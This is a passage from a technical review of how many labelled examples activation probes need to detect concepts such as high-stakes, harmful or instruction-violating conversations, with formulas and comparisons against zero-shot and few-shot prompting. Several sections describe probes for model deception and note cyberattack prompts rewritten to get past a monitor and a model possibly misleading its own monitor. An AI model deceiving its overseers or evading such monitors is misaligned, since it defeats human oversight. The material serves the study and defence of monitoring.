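$$\text{AUROC}(n) = L + \frac{P - L}{1 + (h/n)^k}$$

With $L = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, this is the simple formula from the first section, and $P$ and $h$ mean the same as they did there. $L$ is the AUROC the curve starts from, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises around $h$. At $n = h$, the fraction is half of $P - L$ for any $k$.

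The median half-gain size $h$ was 22 examples for high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. Every training set was half positive, so 22 examples means 11 positives and 11 negatives. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes $9^{1/k}$ times the half-gain size, so a concept with $h = 22$ needs 198 examples if $k = 1$ and 66 if $k = 2$.

An analysis of variance on 383 curves from the four models measured how much of the variation in the logarithm of $h$ each factor explained. The test set accounted for 42–45%, depending on the order in which the factors entered the analysis, and most of that (34% of the total) came from differences between the concepts the test sets belonged to. The generator accounted for 3–5%, the model for 1–2%, and the choice between the general and the detailed prompt for almost nothing.

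So the concept matters far more than the other factors, but it does not determine $h$ closely. About half the variation remained unexplained, including about a fifth that came from which examples a probe happened to train on. For a third of the curves with a measurable gain, the uncertainty in $h$ spans more than a factor of ten. The analysis also excluded flat curves, which have no half-gain size. Most of those were instruction curves that never rose above guessing.

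For the instruction concept, the model that generated the conversations mattered about as much as the test set (22–25% against 20–21%). With 80 examples, Llama's conversations gave an AUROC of 0.80 and DeepSeek's gave 0.72. With 590 examples, DeepSeek's gave 0.93 and Llama's gave 0.88, so choosing a generator from the 80-example results would have meant using the worse one at 590.

Unlike the half-gain size, the plateau depended mostly on the individual test set and hardly at all on the concept. It also changed with the prompt. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 read a test set's texts and wrote five prompts for generating more like them. For one of the instruction sets, the probes trained on the five prompts' examples differed by 0.23 in AUROC at 590 examples. But the half-gain size varied only by a factor of about 1.2 among prompts that stayed close to the test set's kind of conversation.

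A builder whose curve levels off too low should therefore change the data before adding more. Probes trained on real texts of the right kind leveled off at 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated texts of that kind typically leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Under the general prompt, a few curves fell as examples were added. For the instruction concept, probes trained on Llama's conversations scored 0.78 with 80 examples and 0.71 with 590. The fitted formula cannot describe such a curve because it can only level off.

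### Kinds of conversation that teach one another

The instruction concept has six kinds of conversation in its test sets and the other concepts have four, so it might need more data because there is more to cover. To test this, for each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on that kind alone, on all the kinds mixed, and on all the kinds except that one, then used them to score that kind's test set.

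The first two versions give a ratio $R$, the half-gain size of the mixed data divided by that of the kind alone. If examples of every kind help the probe equally on all kinds, a mixed example is as useful as one of the right kind, and $R$ is 1. If examples of one kind don't help with any other, only one in $K$ mixed examples is useful, where $K$ is the number of kinds, and $R$ is $K$. The third version shows how much of the gain remains when the right kind is missing.

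Another measure, $T$, can be computed without learning curves. It is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of example of a concept and tested on the concept's other kinds. The table gives separate medians for generated and real conversations.

| Concept | Source | Half-gain size, one kind | Half-gain size, all kinds | $R$ | Gain kept without the right kind | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
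| High-stakes | generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful | generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful | real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction | generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction | real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

For every concept, a probe needs between 7 and 17 examples to learn one kind of conversation. A probe that only had to spot unjustified refusals would learn about as fast as one that only had to spot dangerous medical procedures. Concepts differ in how much learning one kind of conversation helps with others. A high-stakes probe trained on medical transcriptions already does well on tool-calling records, whereas an instruction probe trained on refusals has learned little about contradicted documents.

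Checkervarty estimates that this accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction and the other concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data. The real-data estimate ranges from 53% to 77% when one test set is left out, depending on which one.

Some of the ratios are larger than the argument allows. For generated instruction data, the median half-gain size is 117 for the mixture and 11 for a single kind, a ratio of about 11 even though there are only six kinds. (The $R$ in the table is lower because it is the median of the individual ratios.) In one test set, where the model answers an earlier question instead of the latest one, $R$ was 32. Examples of the wrong kind may sometimes make a probe worse, not just fail to improve it, but noise could also be the cause, since a single ratio can be off by a factor of ten.

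Checkervarty computed a direction from the class averages of each kind and found the directions about as close to perpendicular under high-stakes as under instruction. The high-stakes kinds therefore do not sit closer together in the model's activations, so closeness does not explain the result. One kind's direction still separated another kind's generated texts with an AUROC of 0.95 for high-stakes, against 0.82 for instruction. Two directions with a low cosine between them can both be good detectors, as the worked example with the $6\sigma$ gap showed. On real texts, these directions transferred about equally badly for all three concepts, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63, and only the trained probes kept the ordering.

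According to the theory in the second section, learning speed depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. Checkervarty tried 118 properties of the test texts as predictors of the half-gain size, including a version of that ratio, whose rank correlation with the half-gain size was only −0.18. None of the 118 was a better predictor than the concept's average. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes that the training texts and the new texts come from the same distributions. That assumption fails when a probe is trained on a mixture of generated conversations and then used on one kind of real conversation, and here the mismatch between kinds mattered more than the gap.

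The half-gain size for a single kind is about ten examples, which may also help explain why Liu and colleagues lost so little accuracy with only ten examples per dataset.

### A rule for the size of the training set

Checkervarty turns the coverage test into a budgeting rule that requires no learning curves. The builder lists the $K$ kinds of conversation the concept covers, generates examples of each, measures $T$, and estimates

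$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

Under this rule, $R$ falls linearly from $K$, when probes transfer no better than guessing ($T = 0.5$), to 1, when they transfer perfectly ($T = 1$). Multiplying $R$ by the need per kind gives the half-gain size of the whole mixture.

For instruction, with six kinds and $T = 0.80$, the rule gives $R = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.20 = 3.0$. For high-stakes, with four kinds and $T = 0.98$, it gives $R = 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.02 = 1.12$. Multiplying $R$ by the examples per kind, 11 for instruction and 7 for high-stakes, predicts half-gain sizes of 33 and 8. The measured sizes were 117 and 8, so the prediction is accurate for high-stakes but less than a third of the measured size for instruction. The rule is more accurate on real instruction texts, where $T = 0.59$ gives $R = 5.1$ and a predicted half-gain size of 87, against a measured 75.

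The estimate of $R$ was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets of real texts and 8 of 13 test sets of generated ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because $R$ has little room to vary when there are only four or six kinds. Always guessing 2.5, a value chosen with hindsight, would have been within a factor of two on 11 of the 14 and 7 of the 13. Checkervarty claims only that $T$ puts concepts in the right order, which it does, and reports that $T$ doesn't predict which test sets within a concept need more data.

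The rule also depends on how finely the builder divides the concept. Suppose she splits each of the six instruction kinds into two near-identical halves. A probe trained on one half transfers almost perfectly to the other half and at 0.80 to the ten other kinds, so $T$ rises to about 0.82. With $K = 12$, the rule gives $R = 5.0$ instead of 3.0, and the recommended budget goes up by two thirds although the concept hasn't changed. The study took its list of kinds from the test sets, but a builder who has never seen the texts her detector will run on has to guess the list.

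$T$ measures how well a probe trained on one kind of example detects the others, but the number of examples needed from a kind depends on how well probes trained on the others detect it. When transfer was measured in this second direction, the three concepts stayed in the same order and the rule was as accurate as before. For deception, however, the direction can matter a great deal. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on a model's spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception did no better than chance on spontaneous deception. A builder with only instructed examples therefore could not assume that they cover the spontaneous kind, even if transfer the other way was excellent.

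### Topping up generated data with real examples

The high-stakes concept comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues' *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short texts on dozens of topics, in four languages, four tones and four lengths, and trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored above 0.99 on generated texts held out from training and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. Some of that drop must come from differences between the generated and outside texts. For example, the generated texts averaged 99 tokens, while the outside tool-calling records averaged 804.

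To measure how many real texts it takes to make up the difference, McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on the generated data and continued its training on between 32 and 256 labelled texts from the same sources as the tests. Adding just 32 improved the probe. Probes that started from generated data did better than probes trained only on the real texts, by a large margin when there were few real texts and a small one at 256. Training on both together, with each real text repeated five times, worked slightly worse than training on the generated texts first and the real ones afterwards.

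The 32 real texts therefore supplement thousands of generated ones. Half of the real texts are positives and half are negatives, so the result doesn't cover a builder who has only two or three real positives and adds generated ones.

Checkervarty's high-stakes curves, which use four of the same six test sources, levelled off at 110 to 170 generated examples. Those examples came from prompts that described the test conversations, so the curves don't show that most of the 8,000 were unnecessary. Describing the test conversations saved several hundred examples here. The general prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.88 with 590 examples, and the detailed prompt exceeded that with 80 or fewer.

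McKenzie and colleagues also found independent signs that probes for high stakes generalize easily from their training examples. A probe trained on one subset of their generated data, such as texts in one language or one tone, worked about as well on the other subsets. One possible reason is vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words labeled 88.9% of the generated training texts correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency". Vocabulary cannot be the whole reason, because the best word-based classifier did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets.

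### When more of the same does not help

Deception behaves more like instruction-following. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT to find which choices matter. Each training pair placed the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the collection of about 200 facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the collection of facts 2.5%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%.

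The number of examples comes from the facts, and the instructions determine which kind of deception those examples show. With a standard pair of instructions ("Pretend you are a deceptive person" and its honest counterpart), the probe averaged 0.689 over ten test sets. On one set, in which models lie under pressure, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on that set to 0.697.

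Picking the best instructions separately for each test set gave an average of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single pair. The higher figure is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the instructions after seeing the test scores. They did not vary the number of facts, so their results give no half-gain size. But probes trained on texts from the test sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which again suggests that the other probes lacked the right kind of example.

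Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Off-policy data are responses that the monitored model did not produce in its ordinary operation, for example because another model wrote them. According to Checkervarty's summary, the effect of how the data were generated varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. They concluded that closing the gap between training and real use may take much more diverse training data. Instruction-following is arguably a similar case, since a fluent and polite reply can answer the wrong question.

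Texts also differ in length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts, and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. An attention probe trained on these prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, often of more than 900,000 tokens.

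More short prompts probably would not have fixed this. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of one of these long prompts, so averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the scores from the request. The averaging probe in the study missed 99% of the long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, its miss rate fell to 1.3%, but its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0% to 1.2% and training cost 22 times as much.

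Kramár and colleagues also found that, for attacks longer than the training prompts, a better rule for combining tokens worked nearly as well as more varied training data. A probe that computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks after training on short prompts alone. But the same probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, which had 41 training examples, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to get past the monitor. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data.

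They also used about 8,800 labelled prompts beyond the training set. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and used these extra prompts to choose the best run and the threshold.

### Three concepts and one probe design

The evidence for Checkervarty's explanation comes from three concepts, and a measure unrelated to data needs would put three concepts in the right order by chance one time in six. The 14 test sets give more detail, but six of them belong to one concept. The results on deception and cyberattacks are consistent with the explanation but don't test it, because neither study traced learning curves for separate kinds of conversation. Tracing those curves for a fourth and fifth concept would be a much stronger test than adding more models or generators, which seem to matter little.

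All the curves also come from one way of combining token scores, and other designs need different amounts of data. McKenzie and colleagues compared several on the same generated texts. The probe that averages over tokens did best with small training sets. The attention probe, and one that combines tokens much as Checkervarty's does, needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best performance and overtake it. A plain average might therefore have had half-gain sizes below 22 and 164, but probably a lower plateau.

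## How many labelled examples does it take to beat a prompt that uses none?

In published comparisons, a trained probe overtakes a zero-shot prompt at anywhere from about 100 labelled examples to more than 500. The probe improves as labelled examples are added, while the prompt's performance stays the same. The probe needs fewer examples when it reads the text together with a question about the concept, and more when the model answering the prompt is good at the task.

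### Where a prompt gets its information

The zero-shot prompt's curve starts high because a model trained on millions of arguments and insults already represents a concept close to harassment, so the prompt only has to identify that concept. The curve stays flat because labelling more texts changes neither the model nor the prompt, unless the builder adds the labelled texts to the prompt or uses them to rewrite it.

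The wording of a prompt also affects what kind of answer the model gives. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares a minimal prompt with an explicit instruction. On film-review sentences, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave the words "negative" and "positive" values of 0.006 and 0.019 after the minimal prompt, and 0.23 and 0.30 after the instruction. If these values are probabilities, as they appear to be, the model was very unlikely to produce either label without an instruction to do so.

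A prompt cannot convey a labelling convention that nobody has written down. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares models at sorting violent attacks by type. On bombings, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95 with no examples, and ConfliBERT, a small model fine-tuned on labelled attacks, reached 0.96. The human coders also used an "Unknown" category for attacks that fit no other type. On that category, three models given no examples scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while ConfliBERT scored 0.65. Words like "explosion" identify a bombing, but a model needs labelled examples to learn when these coders chose "Unknown".

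The same problem can arise with less obvious categories. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that makes decisions without task-specific training, on tasks from 24 earlier papers. It cites Rao and Callison-Burch, who suggest that unstated rating conventions may explain the errors that Jev shares with language models used as judges. If two different models make the same mistakes, the instructions may be incomplete, and a better model would not fix that.

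### How the crossing point depends on the prompt's score

The simple learning curve from the first section gives the crossing point directly. Let $Z$ be the prompt's AUROC, $P$ the probe's plateau and $h$ its half-gain size. Setting the probe's curve equal to $Z$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n^* = h\,\frac{Z - 0.5}{P - Z}$$

The denominator is the gap between the prompt's performance and the probe's plateau. As the prompt's performance approaches the plateau, the number of examples needed grows without limit, and if it exceeds the plateau, no number is enough. The table applies the formula to the first section's two hypothetical detectors.

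| Prompt's AUROC | Plateau 0.85, half-gain size 4 | Plateau 0.95, half-gain size 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.84 | 136 | 93 |
| 0.90 | never | 240 |
| 0.94 | never | 1,320 |

As a prompt improves, each further gain in its AUROC therefore adds more to the number of labelled examples needed to beat it. For the second detector, improving the prompt's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 quadruples that number. Measurement error also matters more near the plateau. If the prompt's true AUROC is 0.90 but the measurement could be off by 0.013 in either direction, the estimated crossing could fall between about 180 and 335 examples.

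### Four detectors on one ChatGPT model

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, compared prompts and probes on four tasks, using a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o. For harassment and violence, they used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. These included single messages and conversations, in English and other languages. For sentiment, they used about 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

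The fourth task was to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI selected because they were hard for GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing had the snapshot answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They drew 10,000 question-answer pairs, half of them correct.

In each task they trained on up to 80% of the texts and tested on the rest, always with equal numbers of positives and negatives in training. They compared four detectors:

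- The zero-shot prompt scores a passage by the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".
- The plain probe is a logistic regression on the activation of the passage's last token, about three quarters of the way through the model.
- Prompted probing applies the same kind of logistic regression to the last token after the model has read both the passage and a question about it.
- The sparse autoencoder probe rewrites each token's activation as features from a dictionary of about 512,000, takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, and fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between the classes.

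Tillman and Mossing wrote two prompt templates. The first begins with an instruction to evaluate whether the text that follows contains violence and to answer "Yes" or "No". The passage comes next, followed by the question "Does the passage contain violence?" The second puts the passage first and the whole request after it.

The second template takes less compute when a developer monitors many concepts at once, because the model can process the passage once and then process a short ending for each concept. The first template puts different text before the passage for each concept, so the model has to process the passage again each time. Probes did almost as well with the second template, so the main results for prompted probing use it.

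In one of the paper's sample passages, a user asks for a story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another, and the assistant refuses. The category is the single word "violence", which neither template defines, so it is unclear whether a refused request counts. Labelled examples can show how to classify such cases.

### Which detector won, and when

Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline, especially against probes with few training examples. Prompted probing made the best use of labels and beat the plain probe by the widest margin when positives were scarce. With plenty of data, the sparse autoencoder probe was about as good as prompted probing, and all three kinds of probe could outperform the zero-shot prompt. The exception was sentiment, where the sparse autoencoder probe lagged with little data. Tillman and Mossing think the last token holds most of the signal in a film review,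 so taking maxima over all tokens mainly adds noise. When they applied the autoencoder to the last token alone, results improved.

The paper plots these results as curves and does not give the number of examples at which each probe passes the prompt. The test sets have 149 positives for harassment and 222 for violence, which implies about 600 and 900 in the training data. Any probe that overtook the prompt on these tasks did so with fewer positives than these training totals, plus an equal number of negatives. Because the harassment test set is small, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the exact crossing point would be uncertain even with a table of values.

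Probes beat the prompt most clearly on false answers, where every kind of probe did substantially better. When asked to check its own answer, the model probably uses much of the same knowledge that produced it. A probe can learn something else from the labels, such as which subjects the model tends to get wrong. Tillman and Mossing kept the same question from appearing in both the training and test data, but questions on similar subjects could still appear in both. The result therefore does not establish that the activations contain a record of whether each particular answer is false.

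They also tested whether the methods still worked on a different kind of text. For both harassment and violence, they trained on English passages and tested on other languages, and made a similar split between single messages and conversations, which gave four comparisons. Among probes that performed equally well on the familiar kind of text, prompted probing did at least as well as the plain probe on the new kind in all four. The sparse autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe in two. The methods differed most when the language changed.

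These comparisons are between probes. A zero-shot prompt can also do worse in another language, but it uses no training texts, so it can't have picked up their quirks. Someone building a detector with labels from only one language has another reason to prefer the prompt, or prompted probing, over a plain probe.

The paper's zero-shot scores are probably too low, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They also used labelled data to choose the layer, the number of autoencoder features and the regularisation strength. Under the first section's rule, those labels would count towards the examples the probes need.

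### Why asking a question first saves examples

Without a question, the last token's activation is used to predict whatever text might come next, and violence in the passage may have little effect on that. With a question, the next token should be "Yes" or "No", so gathering information about violence at the last token helps the model answer. The question should therefore widen the gap between the classes relative to the noise (see the second section), and a wider gap takes fewer examples to find. Tillman and Mossing propose the first half of this explanation, but they did not measure the gap.

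The zero-shot answer is itself close to a probe. A language model computes each token's logit as a dot product between the final activation, after a rescaling, and a vector belonging to that token. "Yes" minus "No" is therefore a dot product with the difference between two vectors:

$$\text{score} = h_{\text{final}}\cdot\left(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}\right)$$

When a prompt uses no labelled examples, the weights that produce the answer come from the model's training. Prompted probing replaces them with weights fitted to the builder's labels. An ordinary probe learns its weights from scratch, so with very few examples it can do worse than the model's own answer.

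Tillman and Mossing froze a prompted probe and trained a second classifier on its score and the model's "Yes" minus "No" score. The combination was roughly as good as the better of the two at each training-set size, but not much better. It protects the builder from using the wrong method at a given size, but the two scores seem to contain much the same information.

The idea of combining prompts with probes is older than its use for monitoring, as the title of a 2022 paper, *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing*, shows. Tillman and Mossing describe their method as a simplified, supervised version of Linear Artificial Tomography, a technique from 2023. That technique asks the model about the concept, takes differences between the resulting activations and uses their main axis as the detector. It needs labels only to decide which end of the axis is positive. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, it levelled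 off below the zero-shot prompt. The original study had found the opposite with Llama 2 models, and Tillman and Mossing suggest the difference arises because GPT-4o is better at answering the question.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made a related comparison for fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. One version added a new classifier on top of the model. The other wrapped each text in a question and trained the model to fill in the answer. They measured how many more examples the classifier version needed to reach the same accuracy as the prompted version, averaged over the accuracies that both versions reached.

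The prompt was worth about 3,500 labelled examples on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, about 750 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and about 280 on a smaller inference test. When the task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using the prompt was equivalent to losing about 420 examples. The versions with and without the prompt were both trained on labelled examples, so these figures measure how much a prompt adds to training, not how many examples it takes to match a zero-shot answer.

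Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, the prompt kept almost all of its advantage, so most of the benefit there came from the question's format rather than the meaning of the answers. With enough data, the model could learn what the names stood for, but on a task with only 250 examples, most of the advantage disappeared.

A recent study has all three curves for the same model. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, tested RoBERTa-large without changing its weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first for 11 datasets that they also used to develop a new method of their own, most of them yes-or-no tasks such as sentiment, and then for six harder ones that they held back, mostly with five or more classes. (The row for 2,048 examples leaves out one dataset that is too small.)

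| Datasets | Training examples | Zero-shot | Plain probe | Prompted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 development | 512 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| 10 development | 2,048 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| 11 development | 8,192 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| 6 held back | 512 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| 6 held back | 8,192 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 72.0 |

On the development datasets, the plain probe needed about 512 examples to match the zero-shot prompt. With that many examples, the prompted probe was almost three points ahead of both, but its lead over the plain probe shrank to about one point at 8,192 examples. On the harder datasets, the plain probe had already passed the zero-shot prompt at 512 examples, probably because tasks such as assigning one to five stars depend on conventions that have to be learned from examples.

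These crossing points understate the number of labels involved, since every method could also use about 1,000 further labelled texts to choose its settings. The zero-shot scores also used some labels, for calibration and, on some datasets, for choosing the wording. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019 and is much weaker than current models. A modern model's zero-shot answers might take more examples to beat, but its activations should also be better, which would help the probe.

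### A hundred labels on company reports

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used four newer models in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B. They detected environmental, social and governance matters, which investors group together as ESG, in sentences from company reports and news articles. Each of the three concepts had 2,000 sentences with labels from three expert annotators.

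They wrapped each sentence in a question that usually included a definition of the concept, so their method is a form of prompted probing. They fitted a linear classifier at nearly every layer, then combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the sentence involved the concept.

With 100 training labels, the probe was at least as accurate as the model's own answer in eight of the 12 combinations of four models and three concepts. With 250 labels this rose to 11, and the last case, Qwen-3-8B on governance, took 500. The probe needed the most labels on governance, where annotators also agreed least. On social matters it was ahead in all four models with 100 labels.

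A probe may need fewer labels to beat the prompt on accuracy than on AUROC. Accuracy counts the model's own answer as positive whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No", and that threshold may be in the wrong place. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers about environmental matters had an accuracy of 0.864 but an AUROC of 0.969, so the model ranked the sentences well but the threshold was poorly placed. A probe trained on 1,000 labels raised accuracy by 7.4 points but AUROC by only 0.014. Using a few labels to move the threshold could have produced much of the accuracy gain in this case.

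Labels helped more on other concepts. Averaged over the 12 cases, the probe with 1,000 labels beat the model's own answer to the prompt by 6.1 accuracy points and by 0.046 in AUROC. But Hazenoot and colleagues report learning curves only for accuracy, so they don't show how many labels the probe needed to beat the prompt in AUROC. They also used hundreds of other labelled sentences to choose the wording and how to combine tokens.

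Their tests of different wordings allow a rough comparison with a plain probe. On governance, they trained last-token probes with 1,000 labels on the bare sentence and on six versions that included a question. The table compares the accuracy of both kinds of probe with that of the model's own answer.

| Model | Own answer | Probe, bare sentence | Probe, best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.858 |
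| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.756 | 0.830 | 0.878 |

On the bare sentence, Qwen-3-8B's probe did not beat the model's own answer even with 1,000 labels, although the 1.6-point gap is within the noise of a 500-sentence test. The scores in the last column are slightly inflated because they take the best of six questions on the same test sentences. Still, all three models gained three to five points from the question, which is often enough to beat the prompt rather than just match it.

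Gemma-4-31B, the largest and newest of the four models, gave the least accurate answers on both social and governance topics. Its accuracy of 0.756 on governance is barely above the 0.73 that a detector would get by always answering "no". About half the sentences it flagged were not about governance, according to the annotators. Hazenoot and colleagues ran this model at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt it. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.856 with 1,600 training labels, higher than any of the models' own answers. Those labels seem to teach a detector what these annotators counted as governance, which a more capable model would not necessarily guess.

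### Adding labelled examples to the prompt

A builder with a few labelled texts can also put them in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The model's weights stay fixed, and it uses the examples only while reading the new text. Performance can then improve as examples are added, but each one makes the prompt longer and increases the compute needed to run it.

Tillman and Mossing added between 1 and 32 randomly chosen examples to the prompt, each in the same format as the question. The examples didn't help, and for harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse. Tillman and Mossing suggest that their passages, often hundreds of tokens long, may have made the prompt too long for the model to use well, or that the examples added little to what the model already knew. Other examples or better prompts might have changed the results.

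Few-shot prompting did work on tables of data in *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark called TabLens. Each task is a yes-or-no prediction about a row in a table, and the tables come from fields such as health care and finance. The benchmark compares language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a neural network trained on synthetic tables to make predictions from a small set of labelled rows.

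Over 32 real datasets, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no labelled rows roughly equalled TabPFN-3 Plus with 16. Grushina and colleagues' table gives average AUROCs of 0.722 and 0.732, but their text gives 0.712 and 0.753. Two mid-sized Qwen models were close behind. The paper replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value. This favours weak detectors, because in practice someone without labels wouldn't know that the ranking was reversed.

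The comparison also depends on the data. On artificial tables with no meaningful subject, zero-shot AUROC fell from about 0.60 to about 0.52 as the tables became more complex, since the model had no relevant knowledge to use. On eight industrial datasets that included free text, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.677 with no examples, while CatBoost, a standard classifier for tables, scored 0.578 with 16. The industrial datasets are the closer parallel because concept detectors also work on text, but TabLens does not test activation probes.

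The first few examples in the prompt helped the language models most. Going from zero to four labelled rows raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC by 0.038, while going from eight to 64 added 0.018. TabPFN-3 Plus kept improving, from 0.696 with four rows to 0.845 with 64 on the 24 older datasets. A trained method can therefore do worse than the prompt at first but, with more examples, overtake even a prompt that includes the same ones.

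This is partly because a description and labelled examples give the model some of the same information. Giving four larger language models the real column names and a description of the task, instead of neither, raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.14 when the prompt had no examples, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 when it had 64. With many examples, GPT-4o-mini did better with neither the names nor the description than with just one of them.

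TabLens also shows how much a more complete definition could help. It uses 24 artificial datasets for which a language model generated both the data and explicit if-then rules for the labels. Five language models given the rules and a task description, but no examples, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86, compared with about 0.72 for TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 examples. With the rules but no description, the models scored only 0.57 to 0.65. This is close to a best case, because the rules came from the same source as the labels, and human annotators seldom have such exact rules.

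### Asking a stronger model instead

Most of these comparisons prompt the same model whose activations the probe uses. The prompt and the probe therefore draw on the same knowledge, and the comparison measures how much labels add to a question. A builder could instead prompt a stronger outside model, which may know more about the concept but has access only to the text. If that model is much better, it raises the flat line without improving the probe, so by the formula above the probe needs more labels to beat the prompt or never does.

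Kramár and colleagues compared probes with prompted models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the prompted models were Flash itself, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Flash Lite. The best probes performed about as well as prompted Flash and Pro, and better than Flash Lite. Eight other wordings of the prompt did not significantly improve the prompted models' results. Because the probes used thousands of labelled prompts, the comparison doesn't show how many examples a probe needs to overtake a prompt, but it shows that a probe can match a prompted model stronger than the one it reads.

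The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and Flash for texts whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. With Flash classifying about 8% of the texts, the combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Tillman and Mossing's combination may have helped less because both of its scores came from a single pass through one model, after the same question.

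An outside model can also supply the labels. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, had GPT-4o label thousands of sentences for concepts such as envy and ambition, then trained probes on smaller models with those labels. They first revised the labelling prompt until it agreed with people on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples, so the prompt itself depended on labelled data. A probe trained this way also learns the prompt's systematic mistakes, and it cannot beat the prompt on a test that treats the prompt's labels as correct.

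The choice of test texts can also make it impossible for a probe to beat a prompt. To study what a model already knows, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the spam and ordinary emails that the model classified correctly when given a few examples in the prompt. That prompt is therefore right on every email they kept, so a probe can at best match it.

For some concepts, the stronger model may still lack the relevant evidence because it reads only the text. If a model gives a plausible answer while intending to mislead, the text may contain no sign of the intent. Asking the model itself would reach the right activations, but a model that misleads its users might also mislead its monitor. Tillman and Mossing warn that the monitoring question could itself cue such behaviour, which would also threaten prompted probing. A plain probe avoids that risk because the model never reads a question, though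 it usually needs more labels.

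## How can a detector be built when there are almost no positive examples?

Some of the concepts that developers most want to detect are very rare. About 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built an earlier moderation system, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

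At one in 10,000, a builder who labels random texts has to read about 100,000 of them to expect ten positives. At half a minute per text, that takes more than 800 hours. To have a 95% chance of finding ten, she would have to plan for about 157,000. (In AxBench's test with 1% positives, they were a hundred times as common.)

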